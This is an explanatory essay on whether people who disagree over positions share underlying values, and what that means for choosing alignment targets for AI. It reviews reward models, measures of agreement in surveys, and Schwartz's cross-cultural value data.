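# Do people share more values than they expect once those values are made explicit? Evidence and consequences for AI alignment

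## What does the claim say, and why does it matter for AI?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people want them to. Some of the work is technical, such as finding training methods that make a system pursue a given aim. The rest is choosing the aim, even though the public disagrees about religion, politics and morals. Some alignment researchers think this disagreement is shallower than it looks. They argue that people who clash over policies and slogans turn out to share many values once someone helps them say what they care about, and that developers could align AI to those shared values. Whether they are right depends mostly on facts about people, which psychologists and survey researchers have studied for decades without AI in mind.

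### Positions, preferences and values

In 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group with a grant from OpenAI, asked a sample of Americans how a chatbot should respond to a user who says she is a Christian girl considering an abortion and asks what she should do. Its report, *OpenAI x DFT*, gives examples of the answers such a question draws, including advice to talk to her local religious leader and the slogan "Her body, her choice".

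Both are positions, meaning policies, rules or slogans that a person defends in a dispute, and they call for different behavior from the chatbot. A preference is a narrower thing, a ranking of particular options. If two people see the same pair of draft replies to the girl, each will pick one, perhaps for a reason that the pick does not reveal.

A value is something a person treats as important in itself and uses to judge whatever options come up. The Institute's later paper, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), borrows a definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor, for whom values are criteria of choice that are not merely instrumental. The paper gives the example of a person choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend. The restaurant has to be open, and it has to allow the intimacy the person wants from the evening.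 Only the intimacy counts as a value, because the opening hours matter only for getting dinner.

Klingefjord and colleagues sort the abortion dispute in this way, with criteria in the last column that came from participants:

| Position | Value in a word or two | Value as a test for the reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Pro-choice" | Freedom, agency | Does it encourage her to choose for herself, with no other agenda? |
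| Follow the religious leader | Authority, tradition | Does it help her find wiser, more experienced people in her life? |

Although the positions conflict, the tests on the right are compatible, because one reply could point the girl towards older people she trusts and still leave the decision to her. This is why moving from positions to values is attractive.

This process leaves out whether abortion is wrong, though. A person who sends the girl to a pastor may care about mentors, or may expect the pastor to tell her not to have one. The Meaning Alignment Institute concedes in a footnote that some rules have no underlying value, and that its interviewing chatbot then tends to find something else that matters to the person. So an interview can end with an agreeable value without identifying the one that motivated the person's position.

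### What ratings leave out

The distinction matters for AI because developers have to train a system to match some description of the behaviour they want, such as a list of principles or a set of ratings. This description is called an alignment target. Klingefjord and colleagues define it more formally as a data structure that developers can turn into an objective function, a formula that scores the model's behaviour. Developers then train the model to maximise that score.

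Human ratings are the classic alignment target. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid raters see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer A a single score r(A). The usual version estimates the probability that a rater prefers A to another answer B as 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The reward model is fitted only to which answers the raters chose, without their reasons for choosing them.

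*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a rating that fits two quite different principles. A user writes a nonsense sentence about having a "flurk" in a "glooben". One answer apologises for not speaking the language and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other, which is longer, names the two unknown words and asks for context. The rater preferred the longer answer and wrote down why: the shorter one seemed a little snarky, and its request for English dismissive. A system inferring principles from the rating alone might well conclude instead that the rater likes detail and precision.

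Collecting more ratings helps only up to a point. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, cites a general form of the problem, which is that any observed behaviour would be optimal under many different reward functions. He also points out that people's choices don't show what they value in situations they rarely meet, such as emergencies. In addition, raters who rank principles differently will prefer different answers to the same prompt. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls their latitude in deciding which answer is better "alignment discretion". A reward model trained on their pooled choices learns some mixture of their priorities that nobody wrote down.

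Much of the research literature overlooks the difference between a preference and a value. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues surveyed 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024 in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (August 2026), and often found "values" used interchangeably with "preferences" and "intentions". They counted 79% of the papers as neither defining nor describing values, and 82% as using preferences in place of values. These figures are rough. The sample grew out of papers citing four founding works, which are largely about learning from human preferences and feedback, so it was likely to lean toward that topic. The survey's readers also agreed only moderately with one another. When judging whether a paper defined value at all, they gave the same answer 75% of the time, which scores 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Still, this loose usage is easy to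 find, even among people who argue against it. Klingefjord and colleagues classify "leftist abortion policies" as a preference, though most people would call it a position.

### An illusion, or a lasting fact?

Researchers at the Meaning Alignment Institute write that people's apparent disagreement about values is "at least partly" an "illusion due to ideological commitments". By ideological commitments they mean rules and slogans that people pick up from their political or religious side, sometimes on issues they have not thought much about. People then mistake a clash of slogans for a clash of values. Klingefjord and colleagues add that differing circumstances can also make people seem to disagree. A single person in a city and a parent in a household of twelve attend to different things, but each might find the other's values sensible if they were in the other's situation.

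The Institute's example is a question from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, about whether we depend too much on science and not enough on faith. Respondents are split. They are not asked what ways of living they think faith or science protects, and the Institute suggests that there might be much more agreement if they were. This is a conjecture, since nobody had collected those answers. The phrase "at least partly" also makes the claim vague, since it would be true whether a tenth of the disagreement were illusory or nearly all of it.

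Gabriel starts from the opposite expectation. He adopts the political philosopher John Rawls's "fact of reasonable pluralism", the idea that people hold different beliefs about value and that evidence and argument will not bring them all to one view, even if somebody had found the true one. He also cites the psychologist Joshua Greene, who holds that decent, morally motivated people come into conflict because their common-sense views of what is right differ. On this view, slogans are not the source of the conflict. An AI built on a single moral doctrine would impose it on everyone who rejects it, which Gabriel regards as a form of domination. He concludes that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection while still disagreeing about morality. Four years later, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) restated this conclusion: the principles should come out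 of a fair process of social deliberation and have people's active endorsement.

Gabriel leaves room for some agreement. One of his three routes to fair principles is an "overlapping consensus", in which people accept the same principle for different reasons, and human rights are his leading candidate. (The others are to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and to combine their views by voting or a similar method.) But he sees a trade-off, because rights against being harmed have wide support but leave most questions open, while rights to goods and services give fuller guidance but have less support. He also worries that people can use the same word to mean different things. Two people can agree that AI should be fair when one means only that it should decide without bias and the other means that its benefits should reach the poor. For such reasons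 he thought talk of an overlapping consensus on AI might be premature.

Gabriel looks for an overlapping consensus, in which people share a principle but have different reasons for it. The Institute expects people to disagree about the rule but share the reasons behind it. Both patterns could occur, even in the same population, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. But the two views carry different risks for a developer. If moral disagreement proves shallow, a fair procedure of Gabriel's kind will still work, with less disagreement to resolve. If it runs deep, a method designed to uncover shared values may yield very little, or only vague phrases that everyone can accept.

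### Four claims in one

The claim that people share more values than they expect, once those values are explicit, contains four statements:

1. People who clash over positions hold values in common.
2. Asking people to state their values in words reveals the common ones.
3. People share more values than they expect to.
4. Knowing which values they share makes disputes easier to settle.

Any of these can be true while others are false, and each would change something different in how developers work.

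If opponents share values, a developer could train one model for all of them. The Institute wants a model that both Republicans and Democrats consider wise, instead of many models tuned to rival groups. Without shared values, developers would have to let behaviour vary by user or country, or rely on a procedure for choosing among principles that some people will dislike. The claim is trivially true if any shared value counts. Nearly everyone cares about their children, for example, but people still disagree about abortion. To be useful to a developer, the shared values must bear on the questions that divide people. They must also be values people hold now, unlike those in Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, which concerns what humanity would want after learning and reflecting more.

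People might share values but find them hard to put into words. Or a human or machine interviewer might suggest an agreeable phrase that the person accepts without having held that view before. If asking people about their values does work, developers should collect raters' reasons and conduct interviews as well as collecting ratings. Bell and colleagues tried something close to this. They used a language model to turn raters' written reasons and people's general statements about how AI should behave into a short constitution, a list of principles for a model to follow. Participants preferred it to a constitution inferred from ratings alone, both for themselves and for widespread use. So the written material contained information that the ratings lacked, though the result does not establish that people's reasons agree with one another. The answers also varied with the question. Raters explaining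 their choices focused on directness and correct answers, while people describing in advance how AI should behave more often raised tone, fairness and safety.

The statement about expectations compares the agreement that exists with the agreement people predict. Two groups could share nearly all their values and already know it, or share few and still be surprised because they expected to share none. Developers' expectations matter too, because a company that assumes deadlock on a topic has a reason to make its model refuse to discuss it, or present both sides without going further. If such assumptions are too pessimistic, the company should measure agreement before settling on neutrality, and its chatbot could truthfully tell users that their opponents share some of their concerns.

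Shared values may not settle disputes, because people can hold the same values and rank them differently. OpenAI faces this problem in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls "be honest" a good value but not a complete decision procedure. Honesty can conflict with warmth, so the Spec has to rank them, and it asks the model to be polite without telling white lies. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues more generally that principles rarely determine how they should be applied. It cites findings that a substantial portion of preference ratings involve cases where principles conflict or favour neither answer.

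The question has become more pressing as developers write values directly into their alignment targets. In October 2026 OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, explaining that models need to understand human values in situations their instructions do not address. Two of the five are human agency and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), agency means strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves, and care includes following relevant social norms. Both sides of the abortion dispute could accept these two values, but they would then have to decide whether the norms of the girl's church are relevant.

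OpenAI reports that its staff could often reach real consensus once they had written down the tradeoffs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. But these were colleagues with a document to finish, and it helped them to spell out where values conflict, not just name the values they shared. If the same held for the public, a developer could publish a set of values with its hard cases worked through and expect many disputes to narrow. If it did not, the alignment target would also need rules of priority, and someone would have to choose them. Gabriel wants that choice made through a fair process.

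## How is agreement about values measured?

Whether opponents share values, and share more than they expect, depends partly on how researchers count agreement. The same answers can yield one figure that sounds like consensus and another that sounds like division. People also look more alike when they rate values one at a time than when they have to choose between them.

### Counting pairs of people

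The simplest measure is the share of people who endorse a value. Another is the probability that two randomly chosen people agree. Suppose 80% of a population want a chatbot to put honesty before kindness, and 20% want the reverse. Two random people both favour honesty with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both favour kindness with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They agree 68% of the time, so nearly one pair in three disagrees. An evenly divided population would still reach 50% on this second measure, the lowest figure possible with two answers.

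The same calculation works for any number of answers. The chance that two people agree is the sum of the squared shares of people giving each answer. *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2015) subtracts this sum from 1 to get the chance that two people answer differently, then averages that chance over many questions from the World Values Survey. Across 76 countries, two people from the same country differed 52.9% of the time on average, ranging from 42.7% in Jordan to 60.2% in Zambia.

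The index treats any two different answers as disagreement, so a person who answers 7 on a ten-point scale disagrees with a neighbour who answers 8 just as much as with one who answers 1. The figure therefore does not mean that people in the same country disagree about half of what matters to them. Offering more answer options also raises the figure, which can make a population look more divided. If people spread evenly over two answers, half of all pairs disagree, and if they spread evenly over ten, nine pairs in ten do. Desmet and colleagues found more disagreement on questions with scales or several unordered answers than on yes-or-no questions.

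### Comparing groups

Cross-cultural researchers more often compare averages. They take the mean rating of each value in two countries and correlate the two lists. The correlation, r, ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when both countries rate the same values above their own averages.

Average ratings can hide disagreement within a country. Suppose that in each of two countries, half the people rate freedom 6 and order 3, while the other half rate freedom 3 and order 5. Both countries average 4.5 for freedom and 4 for order, but half the people in each prefer order, and nobody has the mild preference for freedom that the averages suggest. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (2020) criticises this reliance on a "fictitious middle" person. It proposes grouping individuals by how they rank ten broad values, such as security and benevolence, and then comparing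 how common each group is in each country. The ten values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose questionnaires are widely used in this field. Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2016), in *Within- and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, used one of these questionnaires to sort people into five classes. All 29 European countries they studied were internally diverse, and most were likely to contain some members of every class.

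A correlation also ignores differences in level. If one country rated every value two points lower than another, r would still be 1.

Researchers can compare two groups more fully by measuring how much their distributions of answers overlap. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, recommend reporting this overlap. If the distributions are bell curves of equal spread whose means differ by d standard deviations, the curves cross midway between the means. The shared area then consists of two equal tails, each starting |d|/2 standard deviations from its own curve's mean, so the overlap is 2Φ(−|d|/2), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve lying below x. For d = 0.3, this gives 2 × 0.44, or 88%.

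Another common measure is the share of all variation that lies between groups. With two groups of equal size, each mean is d/2 from the overall mean. The variance between groups is then d²/4 and the variance within them is 1, so the between-group share is d²/(d² + 4).

| Distance between means (d) | Overlap | Share of variance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 88% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 6% |
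| 0.8 | 69% | 14% |
| 1.0 | 62% | 20% |

Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.8 large, but two groups that differ by that much still overlap by 69%. A researcher could correctly report either the large difference or the overlap, and the choice affects how similar the groups seem to readers. When Hanel and colleagues showed people simulated data with d = 0.5 and asked how similar the groups were on a scale from 0 to 100, the average answer was 78 for overlapping curves and 65 for a bar chart of the means. The researchers treat the true overlap, 80%, as the correct answer and conclude that curves are more accurate. But participants were rating similarity in general, which people need not equate with the area the curves share.

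Hanel and colleagues applied the measure to 22 variables in the World Values Survey, including Schwartz's ten values, moral attitudes and trust. The average overlap was 97% between women and men, and 84% between pairs of countries. These averages are of limited use to a developer trying to settle a particular dispute, because overlap can be much lower on particular topics. The lowest overlap between two countries was 6%, on matters such as abortion and homosexuality, which respondents in Pakistan found least justifiable and those in the Netherlands and Sweden found most justifiable.

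They also propose counting two groups as more different than similar only if their overlap is below 50% and their medians are more than half the length of the scale apart. Only 274 of 41,821 comparisons met both conditions. This is a lenient test of similarity, since overlap does not fall below 50% until d reaches about 1.35. The second condition is useful because a low overlap can make two groups look more opposed than they are. For example, India and Libya overlap by only 42% in their trust in science, but typical respondents in both countries are on the trusting side of the scale.

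High overlap between groups can overstate agreement. The two countries divided over freedom and order overlap completely because each contains the same two camps. Even when groups overlap substantially, the people who feel most strongly may come mainly from one of them. With d = 0.5, the higher-scoring group has about three times as many members as the other beyond a point two standard deviations above the lower mean. If those people do most of the arguing, the public dispute will look much more lopsided than the survey results.

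The between-group share is easy to misread as a measure of how much people agree. Desmet and colleagues found that 7.4% of the variation in answers to the World Values Survey lay between countries, so over 92% lay within them. This makes a person's nationality a poor guide to their answers, but people could still disagree a lot, and most of that disagreement would be within countries.

The share between groups can even fall as groups move further apart. Desmet and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of equal size and a question with four possible answers. In one society, 10% of the first group choose answer A and 90% choose B, while the second group does the reverse. Two members of the same group differ 18% of the time and two people from the whole society differ 50% of the time, so the share between groups is (0.50 − 0.18)/0.50 = 64%. In the other society, the first group splits evenly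 between A and B, and the second evenly between C and D. Members of different groups never agree, but the share is only (0.75 − 0.50)/0.75 = 33%, because members of the same group also disagree half the time.

### Rating, ranking and open questions

All these measures are calculated from people's answers, which depend on what they are asked to do. Suppose that on a six-point scale one person rates honesty 6 and warmth 5, and another rates honesty 5 and warmth 6. A survey of ratings would show that both people support both values, but they would disagree if asked which value should take priority when the two conflict.

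Rating scales tend to produce apparent consensus because people can rate one value highly without rating another lower, and most of the values on such lists sound good. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, which uses the 1980 General Social Survey of American adults, identifies people's tendency to call every quality desirable as one of the main problems with ratings. It examines an alternative, a partial ranking of 13 qualities a child might have, including honesty, obedience and good manners. Parents pick the three most desirable qualities and then the best of those, and do the same for the least important. The question includes the caveat that "All of these may be desirable".

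The paper reviews earlier research, which found that ratings and rankings usually put values in a similar order for a whole sample but agreed much less about individuals, mainly because people can give several values the same rating. This matters for the claim that opponents share values, because a tie may mean either that someone cares equally about two values or that they haven't had to choose between them.

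In *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, Lee, Soutar and Louviere compared ratings with a forced choice. They randomly assigned members of an online panel in Western Australia to one of two versions of a survey. In one, 202 people rated Schwartz's values on a scale from −1 to 7. In the other, 404 people saw sets of values and chose the most and least important in each. Each person's score for a value in the second version was the number of times they chose it as most important minus the number of times they chose it as least important, with the difference divided by how often it appeared.

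Eight of the ten average ratings were above the middle of the scale, and four values (universalism, security, self-direction and conformity) tied at 4.36. Under forced choice, scores covered nearly half of the available range, from 0.40 for benevolence to −0.55 for power. Both methods ranked benevolence first and power last. The four tied values were also close together under forced choice, scoring between 0.06 and 0.18, so the rating scale alone doesn't explain their tie.

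Forced choice has its own bias. Each "most important" comes with a "least important", so the scores must average about zero, and a person who cares deeply about all ten values looks the same as one who cares little about any. Rankings have the same problem, since one value can rise only if another falls. They show people's priorities but cannot show that people regard everything on the list as important. Ranking is also harder than rating and by one estimate takes about three times as long, although in the Australian study the forced choice was quicker because the rating questionnaire was so long. Psychologists have not agreed that rankings are better. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) report evidence in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* that ratings are more valid.

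A survey can also force a trade-off by stating a downside of the option it asks about. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2003, when 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq. Support was 43% when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. This question was about a position, but the lesson also applies to values. Measuring support for "honesty" or "safety" without stating a downside is likely to overstate how many people would still choose that value when it conflicts with something else they want.

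Open questions don't suggest answers. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. Of those who heard a list of five issues, 58% chose the economy, but only 35% of those who answered in their own words mentioned it. Without the list, 43% gave an answer that was not among the five, compared with 8% of those who heard it. The list probably reminded some voters of the issue that had mattered most to them and led others to settle for one that was offered.

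People who don't mention a value may still hold it. If two people hold the same ten values and each names three at random when asked what matters, there is a 29% chance (35/120) that they name none in common. In that case, an analyst who treated silence as rejection would wrongly conclude that they share no values. The open-ended responses in PRISM, an international dataset in which people describe what they want from AI, have the same limitation. They show what comes to mind first, so researchers have to ask people whether they also accept the values they left out.

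### Habits of answering, translation and samples

People also tend to give answers that are respectable where they live, which is called social desirability bias. Pew Research Center notes that respondents overstate their church attendance and charitable giving and understate their racial bias, more so when an interviewer is present. This bias can create apparent agreement within a community and exaggerate differences between communities that consider different answers respectable. Some respondents, especially those with less education, tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, so Pew prefers to offer a choice between two opposing statements.

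Others favour the high or low end of a scale. This affected the results of the Australian study, in which Lee and colleagues correlated the ten values with 20 everyday behaviours. With raw ratings, 111 of the 200 correlations were statistically significant, and 86 of these linked a value to a behaviour chosen to express a different value. After the researchers adjusted for each person's average ratings, that number fell from 86 to 20.

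The usual correction is to subtract a person's average rating from each of their ratings. GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends this for comparing people's priorities on Schwartz's scale. Someone who rates honesty 6 and order 4 then gets the same scores as someone who rates them 4 and 2. This removes an error if the second person merely tends to give low ratings, but it removes a real difference if they care less about both values. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* accepts evidence that average ratings carry real information, but subtracts them anyway because it studies trade-offs between values.

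Rating scales can also be hard to translate, because they may need an equivalent in every language for phrases such as "of supreme importance". Lee and colleagues argue that "most" and "least" are easier to translate. Even a well-translated question may lack measurement invariance, which means having the same relationship to the underlying value in each country. Researchers can model a person's rating as a + b × v + noise, where v is how strongly they hold the value. If b differs between countries, the same difference in conviction produces a bigger gap in ratings in one country than in the other. If only a differs, researchers can still study how a value relates to other things within each country, but comparing national averages is unsafe, because the country with the higher a would score higher even if its people held the value no more strongly.

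Researchers can test whether questions work the same way everywhere when they have several questions about each value. Strack and Dobewall examine an earlier finding that Schwartz's model of how values relate to one another "fits somewhat less well in less developed societies", which is some sign of a problem in his data. The World Values Survey, as Hanel and colleagues used it, has only one question per value, so researchers cannot tell from its answers alone whether that question worked the same way everywhere.

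Survey respondents may also differ from the population they represent. One of the three datasets analysed in *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) consists of students and teachers in 67 countries. Educated people in different countries may resemble one another more than the general populations of those countries do, which would inflate agreement. Representative national samples reduce this problem, but the result still depends on how researchers combine them. An average over pairs of countries gives India the same weight as Libya, so it does not estimate agreement between two people drawn at random from the world.

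### Stated values and choices in scenarios

Even a sincere answer may poorly predict which value a person would act on. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared answers to a values questionnaire with choices in concrete situations. They recruited 55 US-born adults online and kept the 47 who passed enough attention checks. Participants first completed one of Schwartz's questionnaires, rating how much they resembled the people in 40 short portraits. They then chose one of four actions in each of about 110 dilemmas drawn from requests for advice on Reddit.

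In one dilemma, a separated mother learns that her son's father is taking the boy to meet his new partner, though the parents had agreed to discuss such introductions first. She could insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to clarify the agreement, focus on her son's enjoyment of the day, or remind the father of the family traditions they had agreed to uphold. Language models wrote the actions so that each expressed a different one of Schwartz's ten values.

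Stated priorities correlated only modestly with choices (r = 0.41). Huang and colleagues interpret this as a gap between knowing and acting, but the evidence for that is thin. The correlation appears to be between the group's average score for each value on the questionnaire and its average in the scenarios. It would therefore rest on only ten pairs of numbers, with a conventional 95% confidence interval of about −0.30 to 0.83. Group averages also cannot show whether individuals acted on their own stated values.

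Some of the mismatch must be noise, since participants who saw the same dilemma twice chose the same action only 69.4% of the time. People may also pick an action for reasons unrelated to the value behind it. For example, proposing a meeting is sensible advice whatever the mother cares about most. Participants also made these choices on a questionnaire, so the results show what people would recommend more than what they would do.

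The study is more informative about averages. The group's average questionnaire profile correlated 0.79 with an earlier published one, which suggests a fairly typical set of priorities. But correlations between individual participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, so some pairs had nearly identical priorities and others had largely opposite ones. In the scenarios, the participants' average choices correlated 0.99 with those of ten language models. A developer could report that as almost perfect alignment with human values, but it doesn't show how well the models matched any one participant.

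## Do people in different countries rank the same values highest?

Much of the evidence that people around the world share values comes from Schwartz's questionnaires. In most countries where researchers have used them, people rate helpfulness and honesty among the most important values and wealth and authority among the least. Yet the World Values Survey has recorded growing differences between countries since 1981, especially over sex, family life and obedience. The two findings come from different kinds of question, and both are compatible with a lot of disagreement within a country.

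### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, describes ten values that he thinks people in all cultures recognise. He derived them from three requirements of human life: satisfying the body's needs, coordinating with other people and keeping groups going. Each of the ten is a broad goal, which narrower values such as honesty or wealth serve. This table condenses the definitions in Schwartz and Bardi's *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (2001):

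| Group | Value | Goal | Narrower values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Freedom, creativity |
| | Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Daring, a varied life |
| | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Enjoying life |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by society's standards | Ambition, influence |
| | Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Wealth, authority |
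| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability | Social order, family security |
| | Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms | Obedience, politeness |
| | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Devoutness, humility |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Honesty, loyalty |
| | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Equality, social justice |

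The values form a circle in roughly this order, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values have compatible aims. For example, benevolence and universalism both put other people's interests ahead of one's own. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, as when pursuing power conflicts with caring about everyone's welfare.

The evidence for the circle is that people who give one value extra weight also tend to favour its neighbours and give less weight to the values opposite. Schwartz and Bardi found a recognisable version of this pattern in all but six of 123 samples. In Schwartz's terms, the dispute over how a chatbot should answer the Christian girl considering an abortion sets self-direction against conformity and tradition. If the circle holds everywhere, people everywhere face that conflict, but they may resolve it differently.

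Schwartz's original questionnaire lists 56 or 57 narrower values. People rate each one as a guiding principle in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to their principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). Because this task is abstract, Schwartz and his collaborators also developed the version with short portraits. One portrait for power, for example, describes a person who wants to be rich and own expensive things. The European Social Survey (2023) adopted Schwartz's approach because researchers lacked a theory-based measure of the broad motives behind people's attitudes. Its version has 21 portraits, three for universalism and two for each of the other broad values, according to GESIS.

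Schwartz and Bardi scored the ten values using 45 items that had nearly the same meaning across cultures, judging by which other items each one correlated with. They left out 11 items whose meaning varied more, including "true friendship", "meaning in life" and "a spiritual life". This makes countries easier to compare, but it limits the common ranking to the values whose meaning varied least. Omitting local values seems to be a smaller problem, because researchers in 18 countries added up to six each, and all of these fit into the existing ten categories.

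### The ranking most countries share

Schwartz and Bardi had data from 63 countries. For 13 of them, they had adult samples that were at least roughly representative of the country or a region within it. They also had data from about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries and about 19,000 students in 54, which let them check whether the same ranking appeared in more places.

| Value | Average rating, 13 adult samples | Standard deviation of country averages | Rank among teachers | Rank among students |
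|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 0.27 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 0.27 | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 0.18 | 3 | 3 |
| Security | 4.38 | 0.42 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 0.47 | 5 | 6 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 0.39 | 6 | 4 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 0.52 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 0.39 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 0.55 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | 2.35 | 0.41 | 10 | 10 |

They then correlated each country's ten averages with those of the other countries in the same set. The median correlation was 0.92 for the adult samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. Even for Chile, the least typical of the 13, the correlation was 0.80.

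These correlations overstate how much countries agree. Stimulation, tradition and power score so much lower than the other values that they largely determine the result. A country that rated the top seven values equally, and the bottom three equally but lower, would still correlate 0.91 with the 13-country average. The American students reached 0.89 even though they ranked achievement second, hedonism third and universalism seventh. Compared with students elsewhere, they rated universalism 1.7 standard deviations lower and achievement 1.7 higher. Singapore's teachers also reached 0.89, though they ranked security first and self-direction fifth. Countries agree that benevolence matters more than power, but they agree much less about the order of the values in between.

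The ranking also depends on which questionnaire items measure each value. Schwartz and Bardi repeatedly split the items at random to estimate how well their ratings would match those from a questionnaire with different items. The average correlation was 0.82, which is lower than the typical country's correlation with the other countries. Agreement was closer in a test on 200 Israeli students, where average ratings from the original questionnaire correlated 0.95 with those from a very different one.

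The clearest exceptions are in Africa. In every black African sample of teachers and students, people on average rated conformity highest and self-direction unusually low. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. Ugandan students correlated only 0.57 with students elsewhere. Unreliable answers probably explain some of this, because several of these samples were among the six that fitted the circle poorly. But unreliable answers would not make the African samples resemble one another, and their correlations with the rest of their region averaged 0.92 for teachers and 0.94 for students. The 13 adult samples could not have revealed this pattern, because the only African one consisted of employed white people in Midrand, South Africa. That sample matched the average better than any other, with a correlation of 0.97.

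Schwartz and Bardi explain the common ranking by what groups need from their members. Above all, a group needs cooperation among people who live closely together, which benevolence supports and the pursuit of power disrupts. It also needs people to work and solve problems, and self-direction encourages this without setting people against each other. People who can never satisfy their own desires will stop contributing, so societies permit hedonism but have little reason to teach it. The people in the African samples had grown up in households averaging more than ten people, and Schwartz and Bardi suggest that such crowding makes obedience to norms more useful and independence more disruptive.

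This explanation is plausible, but they fitted it to a ranking they already had, and they call it tentative. Its treatment of tradition shows how flexible it is. They acknowledge that tradition can help hold a group together, but explain its low rank by saying it has little bearing on everyday dealings with other people. The idea about households would be easier to test, by checking whether the importance of conformity rises with household size elsewhere.

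People may also put benevolence above power because they know which answer sounds better. Schwartz and Bardi reply that in Finland and Israel, people's tendency to present themselves favourably was unrelated to how important they said values were. That evidence compares individuals, so it would miss a pressure that everyone feels equally. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports that 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria, the United States and New Zealand already ranked values in the same pattern as adults. The sample included no African countries, so it cannot show whether children there learn the other ranking equally early.

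### Similar countries, different people

People may still disagree when their countries have similar averages. Fischer and Schwartz examined agreement both between and within countries, using answers from about 169,000 people. Their samples included students, teachers, and representative samples from 19 European countries and from 62 countries in the World Values Survey. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) reports that country explained on average only 2–12% of the variation between individuals in Fischer and Schwartz's study.

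At least 88% of the variation in values is between people in the same country. Two people from the same country therefore typically differ almost as much as two people drawn from the whole sample. The typical gap between them is 94% as large (√0.88) if country explains 12% of the variation, and 99% as large if it explains 2%. Some of the variation within countries comes from careless or inconsistent answers, which make country look less important than it is.

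Conformity was an exception here too, as the only value for which Fischer and Schwartz found signs that people agree with their compatriots and differ from people elsewhere. We would expect this pattern across values if culture determined them.

European data give a better idea of what people within a country disagree about. An earlier, 2013 version of *Within- and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* sorted 61,299 people in 33 countries into six classes by their answers to the 21 portraits. In five of the classes, which held 95% of the population, the average member put self-transcendence above self-enhancement. The classes were more divided over openness and conservation. Classes containing 47% of people favoured conservation, classes containing 15% favoured openness, and the remaining 38% belonged to a class with weak preferences. Every country had members of all six classes, but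 in very different proportions. The class with the strongest preference for self-transcendence made up 36% of the French sample and 4% of the Russian one.

A recent experiment without rating scales also found that people who share a language draw only slightly more similar morals from a story than people who don't. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked 588 people to write the moral of a novel from a plot summary. The novels came from 14 countries, and three people in each of 14 languages read each summary. Software scored how similar the morals were in meaning. The average similarity between morals for the same story was 0.42 when the readers used different languages, and only about 0.01 higher when they used the same one. With only three readers per story in each language, the study could easily miss finer cultural differences.

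Wu and Piper also had language models write morals, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. The models' morals varied less between languages than people's did and covered a narrower set of widely shared values. People still preferred the morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a model can please readers in many countries while leaving out much of the variety in how they understand a story.

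### A map of differences

Countries look much further apart on the best-known map of the World Values Survey's results, which was created by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel and places each country by its average answers. *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries* describes the map's two axes. One runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which emphasise them less. The other runs from survival values, concerned with economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as equality, environmental protection and a say in public decisions. The 2023 version has eight groups of countries, according to *Cultural values and digital gap*. One is an African-Islamic group with high levels of traditional and survival values.

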